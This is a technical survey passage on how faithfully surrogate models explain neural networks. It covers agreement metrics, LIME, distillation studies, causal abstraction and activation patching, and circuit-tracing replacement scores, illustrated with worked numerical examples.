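If a model's loss is 3.0 with its original activations, 3.35 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations set to zero, the reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss. Setting activations to zero does so much damage that almost any sensible reconstruction scores well. If average activations gave a loss of 5, using them as the baseline would lower the score to about 83%. The loss also depends on the word that actually came next in the text, so a reconstruction can change the model's predictions and still recover the loss. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction measures their agreement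 directly.

### Agreement that any model would get

Suppose a network that screens for a rare disease outputs "no" on 95% of inputs. A surrogate that always outputs "no" agrees with the network on 95% of inputs but gives no information about when the network outputs "yes". A decision tree that finds half of the network's "yes" cases, but also outputs "yes" on another 3% of all inputs where the network outputs "no", agrees on only 94.5%. The tree scores lower even though it is the only one of the two that helps predict when the network outputs "yes".

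One remedy is to report agreement separately for each of the network's answers. The constant surrogate gets 100% on "no" and 0% on "yes", while the tree gets about 97% and 50%. Another is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement c that two models would reach by chance, given how often each gives each answer:

κ = (agreement − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 0 for the constant surrogate and about 0.45 for the tree.

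Accuracy creates a similar problem, because two good classifiers agree whenever both are right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of inputs. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model's higher agreement with the third comes from its accuracy, since neither model was trained to copy the third. To find out how much of a student's agreement with its teacher comes from copying, Stanton and colleagues also train a student on a different teacher and measure how often that student agrees with the first teacher.

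### From TREPAN to LIME

Craven and Shavlik already reported label agreement separately from accuracy when they tested TREPAN in the 1990s. TREPAN also uses estimated fidelity to decide where to grow the tree. It expands the node n with the largest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 20% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.02, so it comes before a node that receives 2% and agrees on half.

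An ordinary tree algorithm has little data left for splits near the bottom of the tree, so TREPAN generates artificial examples and uses the network to label them, giving it at least 1,000 examples for each split. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. On four datasets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

On the heart disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%. With two classes and independent errors, they would agree on about 72% of cases, so the measured fidelity of 94.1% is good evidence that the tree copied the network. For recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the expected agreement is 81% and the measured fidelity was 85.7%. This is much weaker evidence, particularly since separately trained models often fail on the same hard examples.

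LIME replaced agreement over the whole dataset with a weighted error around one input x. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is a variant of x with some words or image patches removed, z′ lists which remain, and D is the distance between x and z. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. For text, the explanation may use at most K words.

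A low error means that a short weighted sum reproduces the model's response to deletions from this input. It does not cover other kinds of change. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose behavior no list of present and absent patches can explain. They also suggest estimating faithfulness on the variants that LIME used to fit the explanation. That can overstate the explanation's faithfulness, and testing on new variants would avoid this.

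### Distilled students that do not match their teachers

Distillation shifted the focus from fidelity to accuracy, which people tend to report because they want a small, fast student and mostly care whether its answers are correct. An accurate student may not behave like its teacher, though it is easy to assume that it does.

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a student matches its teacher in self-distillation, where both have the same architecture and a perfect match is possible. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. They also tested ResNet-56, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Agreement on test images there stayed below 80%, even after they added many synthetic images. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible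 only if their predictions differed.

Making the student larger did not improve its agreement with the teacher much, and low agreement also appeared with another architecture, on the larger ImageNet dataset and in text classification. With a teacher made of five networks, the best way of varying the training images raised agreement to only 86%. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well as its own students did.

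The main cause of low fidelity on held-out data was the training itself, since students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one self-distillation experiment with heavily altered images, agreement on the training images was only 60%. Training a smaller network, ResNet-20, for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised agreement from 79% to 83%.

The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore started some students from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. Training reached nearly 100% agreement when the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the mixture, but settled on a poor match when they made up 25% or less. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement. So low fidelity does not prove that a surrogate is too simple to match the original,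 because training may have failed to find a match that exists.

Later studies disagree about how fidelity relates to accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the gains from self-distillation correlate strongly with the student's agreement with the teacher when there is little training data, although agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher.

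*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares distilled students with two controls, using more than 4,000 models trained on images, audio and text. One control was a network trained normally from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order, and the other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The fake teacher frequently produced the largest gains in accuracy, so such gains are poor evidence that a student has learned anything from its teacher. Real teachers made students more similar to them in some settings, but often only slightly.

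Where the effect was substantial, agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern, since students may inherit harmful errors. Some of the asymmetry is expected, though. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the teacher's correct answers, distillation can raise that agreement by at most 5 percentage points, but it has far more room to raise agreement on the teacher's errors. A surrogate for studying the teacher also needs to reproduce its mistakes, even though copied mistakes are bad in a product.

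*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that people who distil a model should report which of the model's properties the student has lost, not only how much of the model's score the student keeps.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off between three properties of a surrogate: its complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the size of the region it is meant to describe. Fixing two of these limits the third. A linear model can be simple and accurate if it covers only a small region, but it gives little information about other inputs.

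The running example f(x) = |x| shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose someone wants to explain the output at x = 0.2 with a straight line, fitted by least squares to inputs spread evenly within a radius r:

| Radius r | Inputs covered | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The line fitted over the widest radius has a shallow slope because it averages over inputs where the output rises with x and inputs where it falls, so the slope understates how strongly the output responds to x. Using two line segments instead of one restores an R² of 1 at every radius but makes the surrogate more complex.

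A real network gives no such clear guide to the right radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii and repeating each fit with new samples. In their half-moons experiment, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius. As the radius grew, fidelity generally fell and the fits varied slightly more. By comparing results across the range, an analyst can tell which conclusions hold when the radius changes.

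The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares how several methods choose their samples. LIME samples around the input itself. GSLS finds the nearest input that the model puts in the other class and samples around that, so its surrogate describes the closest part of the decision boundary. KernelSHAP keeps some of the input's features fixed, replaces the others and weights the results by a formula from game theory.

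These methods are designed to answer different questions, but users may take each one's output as the reason for the model's prediction. For a randomly chosen person in a standard census dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. A fidelity score cannot settle such a conflict, because each surrogate may fit its own neighbourhood well.

### Tests of the scores themselves

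In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the linear surrogate predicted the true costs much less accurately than an ordinary linear regression, despite its high fidelity to the network. Some gap in this direction was expected, because least squares finds the linear model that best fits the true costs, and a linear model fitted to anything else can do better on the test data only by luck.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest 10%. Its typical error on the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the richest areas. The network's predictions were much less accurate in the richest areas, so a stable fidelity score does not show that the network still works.

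In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja evaluate scores for explanations that describe an image classifier in terms of concepts, such as wheels or windows. Each explanation consists of directions in the network's activations that represent the concepts, and weights for each concept's importance. Scoring an explanation requires a surrogate that turns the concepts back into a prediction.

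The check uses explanations whose quality is known in advance. The perfect explanation copies the weights of the network's last layer. A worse one has random importance weights, and the worst has random concepts too. A sound score should fall at each step, but two existing scores did not. One does not use the importance weights, so it gave 100% agreement whether they were right or random. The other trains a small neural network to interpret the concepts, and in one version it gave the perfect explanation 9% and the completely random one 98%. A surrogate that flexible can produce the right answers without help from the explanation.

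Kumar and Ahuja's own score, SURF, simply multiplies each concept's activation by its importance and adds up the results. It compares the probabilities for all classes using

½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|,

which is the share of probability that the surrogate puts in the wrong place. With random importance weights, their surrogate still chose the network's class for 97.5% of images but misplaced 86% of the probability. Published explanation methods showed the same pattern, if less extremely:

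| Explanation method | Label agreement | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 20% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 38% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 63% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 88% |

The first three methods have nearly the same label agreement, but their probabilities differ greatly. The check favours SURF somewhat, because the perfect explanation comes from a linear layer and SURF's surrogate is linear. SURF also applies only to a network's final layer. That layer is the easiest to explain with a weighted sum, so poor results there are a bad sign for these methods.

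*Beyond Prediction Similarity* proposes ShapGAP as an additional measure of faithfulness, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions for completely different reasons.

Chlenski and colleagues found that language models agree much better on the log-odds of yes-or-no answers than on the effects of deleting sentences, but in their revised analysis, much of this apparent advantage came from agreement about the answer rather than about how certain it was. Most models give high log-odds when the answer is yes and low ones when it is no, and these two clusters alone produce a strong correlation. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the median r² was 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for deletions. Among those whose correct answer is no, the medians were 0.41 and 0.43.

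On questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with correlations of about 0.2 for log-odds and over 0.5 for deletions. This comparison is somewhat biased against log-odds, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which lowers the correlation.

The models still differ in which parts of the text matter. Repeated measurements of deletion effects gave an r² of at least 0.91, so noise cannot explain the overall median of 0.45 between models. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered that median to 0.17, while the median for the answers stayed at 0.72. Attention in open models fell on much the same sentences, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention predicted almost none of the deletion effects in another.

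An open model can sometimes be a useful guide to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. For the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word matching and 29% for chance. For the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Its predictions were no more accurate on prompts where it was confident of its answer.

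### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to justify decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who does not know which ones cannot rely on any of them.

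Rudin's other argument applies even to a surrogate with perfect agreement, because the surrogate may use different features from the original model. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a system that uses only the other two. COMPAS may therefore not depend on race beyond those correlations. She recommends using a readable model instead, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

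The argument about features is more serious. Anyone who can run both models on a case can compare their outputs and discard the explanation if they differ, but matching outputs do not show whether the two models relied on the same features.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They note that doctors also give explanations that differ from how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when the AI highlighted parts of the X-ray. The second experiment tested highlighted images rather than a surrogate model, so it supports explanations in general more than surrogates. Neither result helps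 settle disputes about what a system actually uses, such as the one about COMPAS.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding the world. A biologist may use a surrogate to form a hypothesis about a disease, then test it in the laboratory. If the experiment supports the hypothesis, it matters little whether the surrogate described the network correctly. This is a good argument for using surrogates as a source of ideas, but it does not support using them to draw conclusions about the network.

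An approximate explanation can lead to a finding about the model itself, as in an example from Ribeiro and colleagues. They used LIME to explain a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation gave weight to the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. The researchers then confirmed that the high accuracy was misleading by checking the training data, where the word appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were about atheism.

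Such checks matter more when the person who supplies the explanation has something to hide, because that person can select a high-fidelity surrogate that looks fairer than the original model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that local explanations of black-box models are of very limited use when the parties have opposing interests, though they may lead to discoveries when the parties cooperate.

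### Surrogates that equal the original exactly

A simpler model can sometimes compute exactly the same function as the original, so an explanation need not be wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* includes compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the problems that exact optimisation can address. For example, a born-again tree is a single decision tree that replaces an ensemble of trees, such as a random forest, and gives the same answer on every possible input.

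Suppose an ensemble takes the majority vote of three small trees, which output "yes" when x is above 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. At least two trees output "yes" exactly when x is above 0.5, so a single tree with that one test gives the same output as the ensemble for every x.

In general, the thresholds in the ensemble cut the input space into boxes, and the vote is constant within each box. The shallowest equivalent tree then follows from a recursion. A region where the vote never changes needs a depth of 0. Any other region R needs a depth of

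1 + min over splits of max(depth(R₁), depth(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two parts that a split creates. The difficulty is the number of boxes. With 10 features and 9 thresholds for each, there are 10 billion of them. The resulting tree may also be too large to read.

For a born-again tree, δ and ε are both zero on the whole input space, so no test set is needed. Rudin's conclusion still holds, since the simple tree could replace the ensemble. The tree is also only behaviourally faithful. In the example, removing the voter with threshold 0.5 would leave two voters that disagree between 0.2 and 0.8, which cannot be inferred from the tree's single test at 0.5.

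The method does not work for every neural network. If a network outputs "yes" whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, its decision boundary is a diagonal line. A finite tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase.

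## Tests that intervene inside the network

Tests that compare only outputs cannot distinguish the earlier networks f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 for x between −1 and 1, but changing a value inside them can. Suppose we run each network on x = −0.8, record the value of its second hidden neuron, and paste that value into a run on x = 0.5. In f, the neuron goes from 0 to 0.8 and the output rises from 0.5 to 1.3. In h, the neuron goes from 0.5 to 1.8 and the output rises from 0.5 to 1.8. If a network adds the positive part of x to the negative part, the output after the change should be 1.3. This prediction is right for f and wrong for h.

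Reading a network's internal values without changing them gives weaker evidence than intervening on them. A common method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some concept from the network's activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

### Causal abstraction

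The theory behind most intervention tests treats both the network and its surrogate as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The variables are neurons in a network and intermediate results in a program. An intervention sets some variables to fixed values and lets the rest follow their usual rules.

The comparison needs two maps. The abstraction map α sends each state of the network to a state of the program. A second map, ω, sends each intervention on the network to an intervention on the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

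α(state of the network after i) = state of the program after ω(i).

One can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the program. Mathematicians draw these two procedures as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes if both always give the same result.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a version of this condition, called exact transformation, in 2017. Beckers and Halpern gave examples in which it was arguably too flexible, and tightened it by deriving ω from α. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) explain why ω cannot cover every intervention. A program variable may stand for a group of neurons, and fixing only some of them does not fix the variable. Some high-level interventions also make no sense. For example, nobody can change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its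 pressure and volume constant.

Interpretability researchers mostly use a kind of abstraction in which each program variable has its own group of neurons, and the analyst ignores any neurons left over. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to variables that share neurons, since a concept is often spread over many neurons that also represent other things.

### Swapping values between two runs

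The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on a source input, copy the values at one location, and paste them into a run on a base input. The example in the 2021 paper is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that location L holds S.

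Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the program, S is 9 for the source, so swapping S into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 after the swap at L. Other outputs would point to other contents:

| What L contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| a + b | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 |

The network and the program can agree on a single swap by chance. With the source (2, 1, 9), S is 3 in both runs, so whether or not the network uses L, the output should stay at 6. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the program to match for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs.

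Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match:

IIA = P( network's output after the swap = program's output after the swap ).

When the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary agreement between outputs. If the base-source pairs are a random sample, the usual sampling bounds apply to the IIA estimate.

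As with label agreement, a high score can mean very little. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and only 10% of the swaps change its answer. If the network gives the right answers but never uses the chosen location, the swaps never change its output, and IIA is 90%. Reporting the score separately for swaps that should change the answer reveals that the network ignores the location.

Swaps can also reject a program that is right on every input. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

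½ · ( ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ).

They simplify it by dropping the third neuron and reducing the other two to a single yes-or-no variable, whether x₁ is at least x₂. The resulting program returns x₁ if yes and x₂ if no. They present this program as an abstraction of the network, but it fails a swap. For the source (2, 5), the first two neurons are 0 and 3, and the yes-or-no variable is "no". With the base (3, 1), pasting in "no" makes the program return 1, while pasting in 0 and 3 makes the network return ½ · (0 + 3 + 4) = 3.5. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, while the program keeps only its sign.

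In small cases one can test every swap. Another of their examples takes two pairs of shapes as input, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs and 81³, or about 530,000, ways to choose a base and two sources. They wired a network by hand to follow the obvious algorithm and confirmed with code that the diagram commutes for all these interventions.

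The 2021 paper applied the method to networks trained to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A classifier based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and a simpler recurrent network was right 46% of the time. Swaps showed that the BERT classifier partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, but they revealed no such structure in the recurrent network.

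A variable may not have its own neurons. If two neurons store two variables in coordinates tilted by 20°, each neuron mixes both variables, but rotating the coordinates back separates them. Distributed alignment search trains such a rotation until swaps in the new coordinates give the outputs that the program predicts. Because training fits the rotation to particular swaps, researchers must measure the final score on new pairs of inputs.

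### How this differs from a bisimulation

The commuting diagram requires the same one-step matching as a bisimulation. It pairs each network state s with the program state α(s). If the network steps from s to s′, the program must step from α(s) to α(s′). Both systems are deterministic, so the matching holds in both directions.

Causal abstraction is stricter than bisimulation, which can leave out states that no input produces. A swap creates such states, for example S = 9 in a run whose first two inputs are 1 and 2, and the diagram has to commute for them too.

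However, the evidence is usually weaker than a proof, because a typical experiment tests a few thousand swaps and infers the rest statistically. Palumbo and colleagues' replaceability axioms express such a result with an explicit ε.

Geiger and colleagues note that abstract interpretation, a standard formal method for proving properties of programs, is a special case of causal abstraction in which each abstract variable stands for a single concrete one.

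### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely satisfy the diagram exactly. An approximate version requires a distance between program states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the distances. These choices can change the result considerably.

In an example adapted from the same paper, a program adds two whole numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of 10. It computes 17 + 25 as 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The program is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the maximum error is 10. Beckers and colleagues proposed using the maximum error, which corresponds to δ.

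IIA is one such score, and its distance records only whether the outputs match. LIME's fidelity is another, but its interventions are only on the input. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses the same kind of condition to define when a language model simulates a coin toss. A model that writes "Heads" 51% of the time approximately simulates a fair coin if the permitted distance is large enough, but it does not simulate one exactly.

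Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes as many changes as possible that should leave the network's output the same, whereas a swap makes changes that should alter it. The researcher first states which parts of the network matter and what quantity each represents. The algorithm then replaces the value at each important part with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that share the base input's value of that quantity. For the unimportant parts, it uses values from random inputs without this restriction. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

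For the base input (1, 2, 3), the value at L could come from a run on (3, 0, 7), where a + b is also 3, and the representation of c could come from a run on (8, 8, 3), where c is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6.

Scrubbing also distinguishes f from h. Suppose the hypothesis is that the second neuron carries only the negative part of x. For x = 0.5, the negative part is zero, so the neuron's value can be replaced with its value at any positive input, such as 0.9. In f, the second neuron is zero at both inputs, so the output stays at 0.5. In h, the replacement value is 0.1, and the output falls to 0.1.

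Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the program. It uses the program only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, so it does not test whether changing a variable has the effect the program predicts. Average performance can also hide errors, since scrubbing may improve the output on some inputs and worsen it on others.

### A surrogate that matches on one prompt

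Swaps and scrubbing both require an initial hypothesis. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method that produces hypotheses automatically. The researchers applied it to their 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest set of transcoders for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

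With all the replacements made at once, the surrogate chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a surrogate whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

For each prompt that they want to explain, they therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at the values that the original has on that prompt. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. If y is the true MLP output and ŷ the reconstruction, the corrected output is

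ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y.

Every activation and output now equals the original's. But the match holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes, because the error terms are constants measured on it. The match is also not evidence that the transcoder is good, since a transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, with the error terms supplying everything.

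Fixing the attention and normalisation makes the direct effects between features linear, so the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt tokens through the active features to the predicted token. Error terms appear as nodes with outputs but no inputs.

### The replacement and completeness scores

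Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Both start by ignoring the signs of the contributions and scaling them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of the numbers on its edges. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives clear definitions:

- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.
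- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose the graph is a chain in which every node gets 10% of its input from errors. Completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls as the chain grows. For five links, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

This helps explain the results for one prompt, a sentence from a patent document that ends in "telephone". Transcoders that span layers had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Spanning layers shortens the paths, which leaves fewer points where errors can enter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with transcoders that span layers and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

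Shorter paths may also leave out real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in the first layer. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model passes information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the shorter graph is unfaithful. Switching to cross-layer transcoders raised the replacement score but may have made the description of the mechanism less accurate.

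The scores have since come into common use. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, however, the design with the worst reconstruction error came second of four on the replacement score. This was because it had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, and more active features provide more paths that avoid the error nodes.

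In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the full set of ordinary MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because the original's own neurons leave nothing to reconstruct. A score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features and how readable they are. It is also computed entirely from the surrogate's graph, so it cannot be used to tell whether the original uses the same steps. For this reason, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses interventions to check individual connections and the two scores only to measure coverage.

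### Changing features in the original

*Circuit Tracing* tested whether the original model uses the same steps as the graph by changing features inside the model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

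They also measured the match across 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and recording how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which features have large effects on which others.

A stricter test compared how the same change affected later layers in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger sets of features reconstructed activations better, but they matched the original model's effects slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size.

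Three aspects of the method make the successful case studies less impressive. Because the experiment keeps the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to match the graph, and only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect.

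Fixed attention also hides some mechanisms completely. In one multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens through the attention pattern, which is held fixed.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

*Circuit Tracing* cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, who found that existing faithfulness scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate, or patch, parts of the network.

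The running example shows how that can happen. Suppose the circuit is the first neuron of f, and we test it on positive inputs. If we replace the second neuron with zero, the circuit matches f exactly. If we replace it with its average over all inputs from −1 to 1, which is 0.25, every output is too high by 0.25. Its average over positive inputs alone is zero, so using that average also gives an exact match. If we use its values on random inputs, the error is zero about half the time and as much as 1 otherwise.

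Zero patching and random replacement test different claims. Zero patching tests whether the circuit works when the other components are set to zero, and random replacement tests whether it works when they carry values unrelated to the input. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction, provided that the researcher reports which one it passed. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the methods match. Verified patching avoids the choice by covering every possible value, though only in small networks so far.

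### Several explanations that pass the same test

Suppose a network that adds three numbers copies a, b and c into three hidden neurons and then adds them all at once. If S = a + b is aligned with the first two neurons, swapping both from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the program predicts, and every other swap also works. But the program that starts with b + c also passes every swap if its variable is aligned with the last two neurons, and so does the one that starts with a + c, aligned with the first and third. The three programs add the numbers in different orders, and the network uses none of those orders.

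Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is a general problem. Sun and Toneva (2026) summarise the result in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. Neither searching the network for a given algorithm nor working out what a given circuit computes gives a unique answer.

A defender of causal abstraction can reply that each of the three programs correctly predicts the effect of the swaps it describes, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict or edit the network's behaviour. On this view, the mistake is to infer the order of the steps. Anyone who needs the order has to restrict the alignment further. For example, if S has to be the value of a single neuron, all three programs fail.

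### Abstraction maps that do the work themselves

In the last example, the abstraction map adds a and b, although the network has not yet done so. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without limits on the map, one can align almost any network with any algorithm.

For example, suppose a network takes three bits, a, b and c, and should output 1 if b differs from both a and c. One hidden layer only copies the three bits, and the later layers compute the output from them. The hypothesis, which is false, is that this hidden layer computes two comparisons, P (whether a differs from b) and Q (whether b differs from c).

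Swapping single neurons exposes the mistake. For example, we can align P with the neuron that holds a, and use the base (0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1). P is 1 for the source, so the program predicts an output of 1 after the swap. But a is 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs 0.

If the map can be any reversible function, it can translate the bits (a, b, c) into the coordinates (P, Q, b). Setting P to 1 in the base run gives the coordinates (1, 1, 0), which translate back to the bits (1, 0, 1). The network outputs 1 for these bits, as predicted. Every other swap also produces the predicted output, so IIA is 100% even though the layer has computed nothing.

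The test passes because each altered state is the normal state for some other input. If the network gives the right answer on all eight inputs, it must also pass every swap. The intervention test therefore checks only outputs, although it was meant to improve on output tests. Kumar and Ahuja's tests had the same problem with flexible surrogates, which gave high scores to random explanations.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues think this is too restrictive as a general rule, because a network may store some variables in a nonlinear form. They would rather leave the choice of units open and use experiments to find which ones are useful. But if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a high score does not show which choice is better. A compromise is to report the map's complexity and fit an equally complex map to an untrained network. If the untrained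 network scores nearly as well, the map accounts for most of the trained network's score.

### When two models share an interpretation

To avoid choosing an algorithm or a map, Sun and Toneva ask whether two models work in the same way without first working out how they work. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then compare hidden activations, treating two sets as close if a linear transformation nearly turns one into the other. Each round has two comparisons, one per model, which check whether the model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. If this happens s times in n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

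1 − |s/n − 1|.

If variants of one model are indistinguishable from the other model by their activations, each comparison has about even odds, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

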